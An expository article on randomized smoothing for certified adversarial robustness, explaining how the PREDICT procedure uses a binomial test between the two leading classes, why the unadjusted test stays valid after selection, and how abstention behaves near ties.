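# Abstention and hypothesis testing in randomized-smoothing prediction

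## Why a smoothed classifier's prediction has to be estimated

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, such as a neural network that labels photographs, into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. An attacker computes these changes, called adversarial perturbations, for one particular input to make the classifier give a wrong answer, and they are often too slight for a person to notice. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign because of a small sticker on it.

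Stronger attacks have broken most heuristic defences against adversarial perturbations. Smoothing is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance of the input changes the prediction. But nobody can compute a smoothed classifier's prediction exactly when the underlying model is a neural network. In practice, one estimates it from random trials, and the standard procedures abstain when the trials don't give enough evidence for one prediction.

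Lecuyer and colleagues proved a first guarantee of this kind using tools from differential privacy, a theory of limiting how much one record can change the output of a randomized computation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* using Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced the method in its present form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They proved the best guarantee that Gaussian noise allows without further assumptions about the model, and gave two procedures, PREDICT and CERTIFY, for using it on real networks.

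### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The base classifier, f, can be any function that takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and gives back one class. Add to every coordinate of x an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, and run f on the result. The class that comes out is one vote. Fresh noise may produce a different vote, so at a fixed x each class has some probability of being the vote. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class for which that probability is highest:

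g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The top class is the class with the largest vote probability, p_A, and the runner-up is the class with the second largest, p_B. If two classes tie for first place, g is undefined.

The network inside g is still f. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images because a network trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to classify noisy ones well. The noise level σ is the same for all inputs, and choosing it involves a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the guarantee. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered the share of images classified correctly from 67% to 44%, but raised the share classified correctly with a guarantee out to distance 3 from 0% to 12%.

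Voting helps because a small perturbation moves the centre of the noise cloud only slightly compared with the cloud's width. The vote probabilities then shift only slightly too, and a top class with a comfortable lead keeps it. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues puts a number on this. For every perturbation δ whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is less than

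R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

g(x + δ) is the same class as g(x). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ runs the other way, from a probability to the matching z. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. For scale, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel value from 0 to 1, or a thousand pixel values by 8/255 each.

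Most work uses a shorter formula that needs only p_A. All the other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B, and using the symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example this radius is 0.42, about a fifth less than before. The loss is greater when no class has a majority. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14, but the short one gives no radius because its value is positive only when p_A is above one half. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because, in their experiments, the votes outside the top class went mostly to a single runner-up, which makes 1 − p_A close to p_B.

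The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, so in practice these two bounds are enough and nobody needs the exact probabilities. The radius is the largest one provable from those two numbers alone, but a particular g may be robust much further out. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g gives the same answer everywhere and the formula still certifies only an arbitrarily small distance.

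### Why the vote probabilities can only be sampled

The vote probability of a class is the share of the noise distribution that lies in the region where f returns that class. When f is a linear classifier with two classes, each region is one side of a flat boundary, and the more likely class has probability p_A = Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)), where w and b are the classifier's weights and offset. A deep network, however, divides the input space into regions that nobody knows how to describe in a usable way, so there is no formula for the integral of the noise density over them. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the space has about 150,000 dimensions, far too many to evaluate the integral on a grid.

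No exact method exists for a network of ordinary size, and complexity theory gives some reason to think this isn't just a lack of ingenuity. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that counting the inputs on which a network has a given property is #P-hard, even for networks restricted to binary values. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no polynomial-time method is known. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in networks only three neurons wide, on a finite set of inputs, and showed that deciding whether more than half of those inputs give the output zero is complete for PP, the complexity class of majority questions. With two classes, g(x) is the answer to a majority question of much the same form. But neither work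 deals with Gaussian noise, and Bournez and colleagues leave open whether their counting and majority results carry over to a continuous range of inputs. Results of this type also concern the worst networks one could build, which may be unlike the ones people train.

Some kinds of randomness have few enough outcomes that the vote probabilities can be computed exactly, but Gaussian noise has infinitely many. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) presents a defense against attackers who may alter one patch of an image, in which the base classifier receives only one vertical band of the image at a time. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the band has 32 possible positions, and running the network once on each gives the exact vote probabilities.

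Sampling, by contrast, works for any network. The typical error of an estimated vote probability is √(p(1 − p)/n) after n votes, whatever the size of the image or the design of f. At p = 0.5, that is 0.05 for 100 votes and 0.005 for 10,000. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes to certify an image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still puts the usual number at 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats the computation needed for this estimation as the main limitation of the approach.

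### What a set of votes can establish

If f votes on n independent noisy copies of x, the class counts follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts from n rolls of a loaded die with one face per class. Their distribution depends on the network only through the probability of a vote for each class, so elementary statistics is enough for what follows, however complicated the network is.

The class with the most votes in the sample, the leader, may not be the top class. If two classes have true probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the wrong one leads in about 25% of samples of 20 votes, and another 16% are tied. A procedure that always returned the leader would often be wrong about g(x) on such an input, and its output would not indicate the error.

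With two classes, the die is a coin. Suppose it comes up heads 16 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads with probability 0.0059, and a result at least as lopsided in either direction with probability 0.012. The second number is the two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the coin is fair. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. A binomial test compares the p-value with a threshold fixed in advance. At a threshold of 0.05, 16 heads are enough to reject fairness. At 0.001, the failure rate α that Cohen and colleagues used in most of their experiments, it would take 18.

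A lower confidence bound shows how low the coin's probability of heads could plausibly be. The one-sided 95% bound is the probability at which 16 or more heads in 20 tosses would turn up just 5% of the time. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives an upper limit of 0.401, with 5% in the tail, for the proportion of defective items when a sample of 20 contains 4. If tails are counted as defective items, the lower bound for heads is 1 − 0.401 = 0.599. This is above 0.5, so the data support the claim that heads is more likely than tails at the 95% level. At the 99.9% level, the bound drops to about 0.44, and the data no longer support that claim.

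This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k successes in n trials, it equals the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or zero if k is zero. Over repeated samples, the bound lies at or below the true probability with probability at least 1 − α. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lecuyer and colleagues offered as one way to bound the averaged scores in their version, is simpler but looser, and gives 0.53 for the same 16 heads at the 95% level. Li and colleagues already used Clopper–Pearson bounds, at 95%. The bound is still used outside image labelling. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), for instance, uses it to certify perceptual hashes, the fingerprints software uses to recognise copies of known images.

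### The true label, g(x) and the returned answer

The true label, the value g(x) and the returned answer can all differ. The true label is what the picture shows, according to whoever labelled the test set. The value g(x) is the class that f would choose most often over all possible noise. The returned answer is what a procedure reports after a finite number of votes.

Cohen and colleagues call an answer correct if it equals the true label and accurate if it equals g(x). An answer can be one without the other. Suppose a photograph shows a beagle and g(x) is "foxhound". A procedure that returns "foxhound" is accurate but incorrect, and one that returns "beagle" because of an unlucky draw of the noise is correct but inaccurate. The terms are slightly awkward because a classifier's "accuracy" on a test set, here as elsewhere in machine learning, means the share of its answers that are correct.

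The statistical guarantees cover only accuracy in the narrow sense of agreement with g(x). When Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with 10,000 votes per image and σ = 0.25, 69% of the answers were both correct and accurate, 30% were accurate but incorrect because g itself misclassified the image, and the procedure abstained on the remaining 1%. The proportion of inaccurate answers was zero to two decimal places. (Since g(x) cannot be computed exactly, they used the leading class among 100,000 votes in its place.) Similarly, a valid certificate around a misclassified image guarantees that g makes the same mistake everywhere within the certified radius.

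### Two uses of hypothesis testing

Randomized smoothing uses hypothesis testing in two places. One is the proof of the radius. The task there is to judge from a single noisy image whether the noise was centred on x or on x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible test for choosing between two distributions. Any base classifier f amounts to such a test, because it votes for the top class on some noisy images and not on others. No f can therefore separate the two cases better than the optimal test, which limits how much the vote probabilities can differ between x and x + δ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents standard smoothing in these terms. The proof takes the probabilities, or bounds on them, as given, so it involves no data and has no failure rate.

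The other use is the binomial test on the votes, which decides whether a particular sample justifies an answer. This use involves data, which can be misleading, and α limits how often they are. Abstention and its error guarantees apply only to this use.

PREDICT returns the class with the most votes if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise abstains. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius within which g predicts that class, or abstains.

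## The binomial test between the two leading classes

Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure takes an input x, the base classifier f, the noise level σ, a number of votes n and a failure rate α, and runs as follows.

1. Run f on n noisy copies of x and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two largest counts: n_A for the leader and n_B for the class in second place.
3. Compute the two-sided p-value of n_A under Binomial(n_A + n_B, 1/2), which is the distribution of the number of heads in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin.
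4. Return the leader if the p-value is at most α. Otherwise abstain.

If the two classes had the same vote probability, each vote for one of them would be equally likely to have gone to the other, so the test uses a fair coin as its null hypothesis. It leaves out votes for the remaining classes because they carry no information about which of the two is more likely. The counts n_A and n_B belong to the classes with the most and second-most votes in the sample, which may not be the true top class and runner-up.

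Since the distribution for a fair coin is symmetric, the two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting n_A or more heads:

p-value = 2 × P(Binomial(n_A + n_B, 1/2) ≥ n_A).

If the two counts are equal, the p-value is 1 and PREDICT abstains.

### How large a lead is enough

Suppose there are only two classes, with n = 100 and α = 0.001. A fair coin gives 67 or more heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.00044. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.00087, so PREDICT returns the leading class when the votes are 67 to 33. At 66 to 34, the p-value is 0.0018, so PREDICT abstains.

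With many classes, a leader can pass the test with far fewer votes. Suppose it has 32 of the 100 votes, the second-placed class has 8, and the other 60 are scattered over classes with at most 8 each. The test uses only the 40 votes for the top two classes. A fair coin gives 32 or more heads in 40 tosses with probability 0.00009, so the p-value is 0.00018 and PREDICT returns the leader. It would still do so if the second-placed class had 10 votes (p = 0.00094), but not if it had 11 (p = 0.0019). CERTIFY would abstain in all these cases because it requires evidence that one class has a majority.

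The table gives the narrowest result that passes at α = 0.001 for several values of n_A + n_B.

| Votes for the two leading classes | Narrowest result that passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 to 0 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 18 to 2 | 0.00040 |
| 40 | 31 to 9 | 0.00068 |
| 100 | 67 to 33 | 0.00087 |
| 1,000 | 553 to 447 | 0.00089 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 to 4,834 | 0.00093 |

With ten votes or fewer, PREDICT always abstains at this α, because even a unanimous result has a p-value of about 0.002 or more. For larger totals, the lead must be at least about 3.29 × √(n_A + n_B) to avoid abstaining, because a normal variable falls more than 3.29 standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.001. As the total increases, the required lead grows in votes but shrinks as a share of the total, from 34% at 100 votes to 3.3% at 10,000.

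### Choosing the classes after seeing the votes

A p-value is normally valid only if one chooses the hypothesis before seeing the data. PREDICT uses the votes twice, first to choose which two classes to compare and then to compare them. The leading class may be ahead partly by luck. If ten classes are equally likely, each gets 10 of 100 votes on average, but the leader typically gets about 15. Comparing the leader with a class picked in advance would therefore overstate the evidence that it is really more likely.

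*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) discusses a published mistake of this sort. The psychologists Uhls and Greenfield asked 20 schoolchildren which of seven values they most hoped to embody as adults. Fame came first with 8 answers and benevolence second with 5. Uhls and Greenfield reported fame as the most likely answer, with a significance level of 0.006, after testing whether its probability was larger than 1/7. But several values can have a probability above 1/7, so this test doesn't show that fame is the most popular. The two-sided binomial test of fame against benevolence gives a p-value of 0.58.

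One could repair PREDICT by correcting for the number of comparisons it might have made. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides α by that number. This would be safe, but PREDICT would abstain more often. If 100 votes all went to two classes, the leader would need 80 of them instead of 67.

Hung and Fithian proved that no such correction is necessary. Their main example is a Quinnipiac University poll of 890 Iowa Republicans from February 2016, in which Donald Trump had 31% and Ted Cruz 24%, or about 276 votes to 214. They treat the published percentages as raw vote shares from a simple random sample, which simplifies the pollsters' method. If Trump and Cruz had equal support, Trump's share of their 490 votes would follow Binomial(490, 1/2), and the two-sided p-value is 0.006. One can therefore conclude at the 0.05 level that Trump was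 ahead of every other candidate, without adjusting for the number of candidates or for having picked Trump because he led. PREDICT would abstain on the same counts at α = 0.001.

### Why the unadjusted test is valid

An informal reason is that although chance has inflated the leader's count the most, or close to it, the test compares that count with the runner-up's, which chance has probably inflated too. The proof makes this precise, and its central idea is to consider only the samples in which a given class leads.

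It's enough to show that, for each class other than the top class, PREDICT returns that class in at most a fraction α of the samples in which it leads. The same bound then holds for all these classes together, because each sample has only one leader (Hung and Fithian break ties at random).

The claim that the leader is the top class is false if even one rival is at least as likely. To test the claim, one can compute a p-value against each rival and accept the claim only if the largest p-value is at most α. If some rival is at least as likely as the leader, the p-value against that rival is at most α with probability at most α. The largest p-value can be at most α only if this one is, so the probability of wrongly accepting the claim is also at most α. This holds even if we don't know which rival makes the claim false.

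**Allowing for the selection.** Now fix one rival. Hold the counts of all the other classes at their observed values, and hold the combined total of the leader and this rival fixed too. If the two are equally likely, the leader's part of that total behaves like the number of heads from a fair coin. But the comparison should include only samples in which this class leads, so the right p-value is a ratio:

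p-value against the rival = P(leader gets its observed count or more) / P(leader gets enough votes to lead),

with both probabilities computed for the fair coin. Equal probabilities are the least favourable case. If the rival is more likely than the leader, large counts for the leader are rarer still.

Suppose ten votes split 6, 3 and 1. The leader and the second-placed class have nine votes between them. If each of these votes were a fair coin flip, the leader would get six or more with probability 130/512, and at least the five it needs to lead with probability 256/512. The p-value is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.51. The leader and the third-placed class have seven votes between them. Under the same assumption, the leader would get six or more with probability 8/128, and at least the four it needs to beat the second-placed class with probability 64/128, which gives a p-value of 0.125.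 As expected, the comparison with the second-placed class gives the larger p-value.

Hung and Fithian use a property called Schur-concavity to prove that the second-placed class always gives the largest p-value. A function of several counts is Schur-concave if making the counts more even, while keeping their total the same, never lowers its value. The function here is the number of orders in which n votes could arrive to produce the given counts, n!/(n₁! n₂! … n_K!) for K classes. For example, four votes can split 2–2 in six orders, 3–1 in four and 4–0 in one. If two classes are equally likely, moving votes between them changes the probability of the counts only through this number.

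If the leader had won a few more votes, taking them from the second-placed class would leave the counts more even than taking them from the third-placed class. Results more extreme than the observed one therefore have more weight in the comparison with second place than in the comparison with third.

If the leader had won fewer votes, giving the lost votes to the third-placed class would leave the counts more even than giving them to the second-placed class. The leader can also lose more votes to the third-placed class before it loses the lead. For both reasons, results less extreme than the observed one have more weight in the comparison with third place than in the comparison with second place.

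The p-value is the total weight of the observed and more extreme results, divided by the total weight of all results in which the leader still leads. When the leader is compared with second place instead of third, the numerator is larger, and the less extreme results, which count only in the denominator, weigh less. The p-value against second place is therefore at least as large as the p-value against third. The same argument applies to every lower place, so only the comparison with second place needs computing.

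The factor of two comes from dividing by the probability that class A leads. Class A leads when it has more than half of the combined votes for A and the second-placed class, because no other class has more votes than second place. Under a fair coin, this happens with probability 1/2 if ties split evenly. Dividing the tail probability by 1/2 doubles it, so the p-value is 2 × P(Binomial(n_A + n_B, 1/2) ≥ n_A), which is exactly the ordinary two-sided p-value in PREDICT.

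Doubling the one-sided p-value accounts for the leading class being chosen from the same data used to test it, whereas doubling usually allows for a difference in either direction. Hung and Fithian point out that a one-sided test would be enough if the two classes had been chosen using an independent sample. They find it surprising that the adjustment needed for two classes is also enough for a thousand.

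### From the theorem to the guarantee

Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues follows in one line. PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) only if a wrong class leads and the test passes anyway, so

P(PREDICT returns a wrong class) = P(a wrong class leads) × P(the test passes, given that a wrong class leads) ≤ 1 × α.

With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns g(x) or abstains. The probability is over the random noise, for one fixed input. This guarantee holds for any f, any number of classes and any number of votes, though PREDICT abstains more often when there are few votes. The guarantee doesn't limit how often PREDICT abstains, so a procedure that always abstained would also satisfy it.

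The proof replaces the probability that a wrong class leads with 1, which is generous. Hung and Fithian show that the top class leads with probability at least 1/K. Take any sample in which some other class leads, and swap that class's count with the top class's count. The new sample is at least as probable as the old one, and the top class leads in it. No class can therefore be more likely to lead than the top class, and one of the K classes must lead. This gives a sharper bound on the error:

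P(PREDICT returns a wrong class) ≤ α(1 − 1/K).

At α = 0.001, the bound is 0.0005 for two classes, 0.0009 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.000999 for ImageNet. Hung and Fithian suggest closing the gap between the bound and α by testing at αK/(K − 1) instead of α. With two classes, this doubles the threshold to 0.002, so a result of 66 to 34 becomes enough to return a prediction. On ImageNet, it makes no practical difference.

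Cohen and colleagues overstate slightly when they write in their proof that the test passes with probability "exactly α" if a wrong class leads. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the p-value can take only certain values, and Hung and Fithian reach α exactly only by randomising at the threshold. With two classes, 100 votes and α = 0.001, the test would have to return the leader about 14% of the time when the vote is 66 to 34. Cohen and colleagues compute the p-value with SciPy, a Python library, and compare it with α without randomising, so in this case the probability is at most 0.00087.

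Even a randomised test has an error probability of α only in the worst case, where the wrong class is as likely as the top class. The probability is lower when the wrong class is less likely. The overstatement doesn't affect Proposition 1, which needs only "at most α", but it means one shouldn't read α as PREDICT's actual error rate on an ordinary input.

### What the adaptive threshold gains

According to Hung and Fithian, the best earlier finite-sample method for identifying the most likely class was Gupta and Nagel's, from 1967. It keeps every class within d votes of the leader, with d chosen so that the kept set contains the most likely class with probability at least 1 − α. It selects a single class only if all the others are more than d votes behind.

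The number d depends on n and K but not on the votes, so it has to be large enough for the worst case, which is usually two classes with half the probability each. For n = 100 and α = 0.001, d is about 31. PREDICT also compares the lead with a threshold, but its threshold depends on n_A + n_B. In the example with 32 votes to 8, that threshold is about 21, so the lead of 24 passes PREDICT's test but fails the older one.

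Hung and Fithian compared the two methods by their power, here the probability that the method identifies the top class, at α = 0.05. In one case with 50 respondents and ten candidates, one candidate had 30% support and the other nine shared the rest equally. Hung and Fithian's test had a power of about 0.3 in this case, against about 0.1 for Gupta and Nagel's. They ran their own test at αK/(K − 1) so that both methods had the same limit on the overall error rate. The two tests are the same when there are two candidates, and the advantage of Hung and Fithian's test grows with the number of candidates.

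For smoothed classifiers, the gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The adaptive test helps most when f spreads its votes outside the top class thinly over many others, but Cohen and colleagues found that these votes mostly go to a single runner-up. In that case n_A + n_B is close to n, and the two thresholds are nearly the same. The adaptive test requires no extra computation.

### A simpler derivation and two corrections

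*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) derives the same kind of test from a general rule for p-values that are used only after someone has looked at them. With two classes, the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that class 1 is no more likely than class 2 falls below 1/2 exactly when class 1 leads, ignoring ties. If one tests this hypothesis only when class 1 leads, then in the least favourable case the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 instead of between 0 and 1, so doubling it restores the usual scale.

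More generally, let s(u) be the probability of going ahead with the test when the p-value is u. The corrected p-value is the area under s from 0 to the observed value, divided by the area from 0 to 1. Sood proves that this correction works whenever the p-value's density under the null hypothesis never decreases between 0 and 1, and shows that the p-values in common use have this property (discrete ones after some randomisation). The derivation doesn't need Schur-concavity, but without it every rival needs a separate test, which would mean 999 tests on ImageNet instead of one.

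Sood also finds two faults in the original paper. One concerns the suggestion to test at αK/(K − 1). If the claim is that the leader is strictly more likely than every other class, this level fails when two classes tie for first place. Every answer is then false, whichever of the two leads, so the factor 1 − 1/K disappears from the error bound. This problem does not affect PREDICT, whose claim is that the leader equals g(x), because g(x) is undefined at an exact tie. Wherever g(x) is defined, one class is strictly the most likely and the sharper bound applies. The next section covers how PREDICT behaves close to a tie.

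The other fault is that Hung and Fithian's p-values against individual rivals treat a tie for the lead as if only two classes could share it. In a three-way tie, a random draw picks each class with probability 1/3, not 1/2, which distorts the conditional distribution. Sood simulated three independent binomial counts, each out of four trials with success probability 1/2, and found that the error rate of the test of the leader against one particular rival exceeded the nominal 0.1.

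PREDICT's guarantee also holds here, because PREDICT always abstains when the lead is tied. Suppose that a wrong class and the top class together have m votes, and that the remaining class with the most votes has M. If M is below m/2, a three-way tie for the lead is impossible and the earlier argument still applies.

If M is m/2 or more, the wrong class can lead outright only with more than M votes, which puts the class with M votes in second place. Let c be the smallest count at which the wrong class would then pass the test. Given that the wrong class has more than M of the m votes, its chance of having c or more is greatest when the two classes are equally likely. That chance is no greater than the chance of c or more heads in c + M tosses of a fair coin, given more than M heads, because the extra tosses make high counts more likely. Since c + M tosses give more than M heads at least half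 the time, the chance for the coin is at most 2 × P(Binomial(c + M, 1/2) ≥ c). This bound is PREDICT's p-value at c votes to M, which is at most α by the choice of c.

### Testing more than the first place

Hung and Fithian extend their test to bound how far ahead the leader is. In the Iowa poll, they conclude with 95% confidence that Trump had at least 1.075 times as much support as Cruz or any other candidate. A tighter version of the method raises this ratio to 1.108. PREDICT does not use such bounds. A ratio would not be enough to compute a certified radius, because the formula needs bounds on p_A and p_B themselves.

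The test also extends to lower places. The procedure compares first place with second, second with third, and so on, using the same two-sided test at level α, and stops at the first comparison that is not significant. With probability at least 1 − α, all the confirmed places are right. In the Iowa poll, the procedure confirms the first four places at the 0.05 level and stops at the fifth because Rand Paul and Jeb Bush are tied on 36 votes.

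The probability that the confirmed order contains any mistake is at most α, even though the procedure runs several tests at level α. If the order contains a mistake, the procedure must have passed the test at the highest place where the order is wrong, which happens with probability at most α. Results further down the list can't add to the probability that the order contains a mistake.

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses this result for classifiers that return several candidate labels, as search engines and image-recognition services often do. Its smoothed classifier returns the set of the k classes with the largest vote probabilities. The procedure for estimating this set draws n votes, takes the k + 1 largest counts and tests each adjacent pair at level α. It returns the top k classes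 if all k tests pass and abstains otherwise. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns the right set. For k = 1, it is the same as PREDICT.

The top-k test needs more evidence than PREDICT. At α = 0.001, PREDICT can answer after 11 votes if they are unanimous. With k = 2, the second-placed class needs at least 11 votes to pass the test against third place, even if third place has no votes. The leader then needs 34 votes to pass against second place, so the procedure can't answer with fewer than 45 votes. Some of this extra evidence is unavoidable. If f gives 98 of 100 votes to one class and one each to two others, the votes are enough to identify the first-placed class but not the second.

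The procedure is also stricter than its output requires, because it confirms the order of the k classes but returns only the set. Suppose two classes get 45 and 44 of 100 votes and no other class gets more than 3. There is little doubt about which two classes belong in the set, but the first comparison, 45 against 44, has a p-value of 1, so the procedure abstains.

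## What the guarantee says when the top two classes are close

PREDICT's error bound doesn't depend on the vote probabilities p_A and p_B. On any fixed input where g(x) is defined, PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α, whether the top class gets 99% of f's votes or leads the runner-up by one part in a million.

As the gap between p_A and p_B shrinks, PREDICT returns g(x) less often. Almost all of that decrease becomes abstention, because PREDICT returns a wrong answer with probability at most α.

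The table gives the exact binomial probability that PREDICT returns an answer, right or wrong, when there are two classes and α = 0.001.

| p_A | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (tie) | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.51 | 0.11% | 0.36% | 9.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.98% | 44% | over 99.99% |
| 0.60 | 9.1% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.70 | 78% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If p_A = 0.55, the top class gets 55 of 100 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It needs at least 67 for PREDICT to return it, which happens in only about 1% of runs. With 1,000 votes, it needs 553 and gets 550 on average, so PREDICT answers a little less than half the time. With 10,000 votes, it needs 5,166 and gets 5,500 on average, and the probability of abstaining falls to about one in 100 billion.

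PREDICT rarely returns the wrong class, even when the top two classes are close. At p_A = 0.55 and 100 votes, it does so about 8 times in a million. With two classes, the probability of a wrong answer is highest when they are almost tied, where it is slightly below 0.0005.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the same trade-off for certification. People usually fix α at 0.001 and n at 100,000, without controlling the probability of the other kind of error, failing to certify a robust input. That probability is exponentially small in n for inputs far from the threshold, so most of the votes are unnecessary, but 100,000 votes may still be too few for inputs very close to it.

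### How many votes a given gap needs

PREDICT compares only two counts, and Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, treat such a comparison as a series of tosses of a coin that comes up heads with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Suppose m votes go to the top class and the runner-up together. The top class is then ahead by m × (p_A − p_B)/(p_A + p_B) votes on average. To pass the test at α = 0.001, it needs a lead of about 3.29 × √m. The average lead reaches this value when

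m ≈ 10.8 × (p_A + p_B)²/(p_A − p_B)².

Only a share p_A + p_B of all votes goes to these two classes, so the total number of votes is m divided by that share:

n ≈ 10.8 × (p_A + p_B)/(p_A − p_B)².

With this many votes, PREDICT answers about half the time. For p_A = 0.55 and p_B = 0.45, the rule gives 1,080 votes, which is consistent with the 44% answer rate in the table for 1,000 votes. For PREDICT to answer 99% of the time, the average lead must be 2.33 standard deviations above the required lead. This raises the constant from 10.8 to about 31.6, and the number of votes to about 3,200.

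The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the top two classes, because over n votes the average lead grows in proportion to n and its random variation in proportion to √n. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of votes needed.

The sum p_A + p_B measures how much noise there is in the lead. Votes for other classes don't change the lead, so if most votes go elsewhere, the lead varies less. A gap of 0.02 takes about 27,000 votes when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, but only 2,700 when they are 0.06 and 0.04. (The rule assumes one clear runner-up. If many classes share second place, one of them will probably be lucky, and PREDICT needs somewhat more votes.)

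The constant depends only weakly on α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the constant from 10.8 to 23.9, so a guarantee a thousand times stricter requires a little over twice as many votes.

For a linear base classifier with two classes, the certified radius R computed from the exact probabilities is the true distance from x to the decision boundary. For small R the gap is about 0.8 × R/σ, so the rule becomes n ≈ 17 × (σ/R)². PREDICT therefore mostly abstains within about 4.1 × σ/√n of the boundary. This distance is roughly 0.4σ with 100 votes and 0.04σ with 10,000.

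Could a better procedure manage with far fewer votes? Shah, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries*, studied procedures that keep drawing votes until they can name the most likely class, with an error probability of at most δ on every distribution. They proved that any such procedure needs at least

p_A/(p_A − p_B)² × ln(1/(2.4δ))

votes on average. Their proof first arrives at p_A + p_B in the numerator and then replaces it with the smaller p_A, so the dependence on the two probabilities is the same as in the rule for PREDICT. Jain and colleagues restate the bound in a sharper form. For p_A = 0.55, two classes and δ = 0.001, that form gives about 1,200 votes, so PREDICT's 3,200 is within a factor of three of the best possible average.

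Votes on a language model's answers follow a similar rule. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and returns the most frequent. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² as a sufficient number of samples for the most likely answer to lead with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the top two probabilities, and constructs a case in which 1/Δ² samples are too few. Both figures depend on the top two probabilities only through their gap. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) give a bound that also depends on their sum. The error falls exponentially in the number of samples, at a rate of at least (p_A − p_B)²/(2(p_A + p_B)) per sample.

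Self-consistency always returns the answer with the most votes, though, so a bound of this type is useful only to someone who knows how large the gap is. PREDICT's guarantee holds without that knowledge, but in exchange PREDICT sometimes abstains.

### At a tie and just beside it

If two classes tie for first place, g(x) is undefined, so no answer counts as right or wrong. Each class has a rival at least as likely as itself, so by the argument in the previous section PREDICT returns any class at all with probability at most α and abstains with probability at least 1 − α. By symmetry, it returns each of the two tied classes with probability at most α/2. With two classes, 100 votes and α = 0.001, it returns each class with probability 0.00044.

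An exact tie is unlikely on a real image, but it matters because PREDICT's output probabilities change continuously with p_A and p_B. When p_A and p_B are almost equal, g(x) is defined, but PREDICT behaves almost exactly as it does at a tie. More votes don't remove the problem, since for any n some gaps are too small to resolve with n votes. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody can decide in advance how many samples will be enough when p_A may be arbitrarily close to one half.

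Any procedure that uses a fixed number of votes and satisfies the same guarantee on every input shares this weakness with PREDICT. When class 1 is slightly less likely than class 2, the procedure can return class 1 with probability at most α. Because the number of votes is fixed, that probability barely changes if class 1 becomes slightly more likely than class 2 instead. The same bound holds approximately for class 2, so the procedure answers with probability at most about 2α when the input is close to a two-way tie.

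### How many of the answers are wrong

The bound applies to all runs of PREDICT on an input, including the ones that end in abstention. It is not a bound on the share of answers that are wrong. For one input, that share is

P(wrong | answer) = P(wrong answer)/P(answer) ≤ α/P(answer),

and when PREDICT answers with probability α or less, the right-hand side is at least 1 and tells us nothing.

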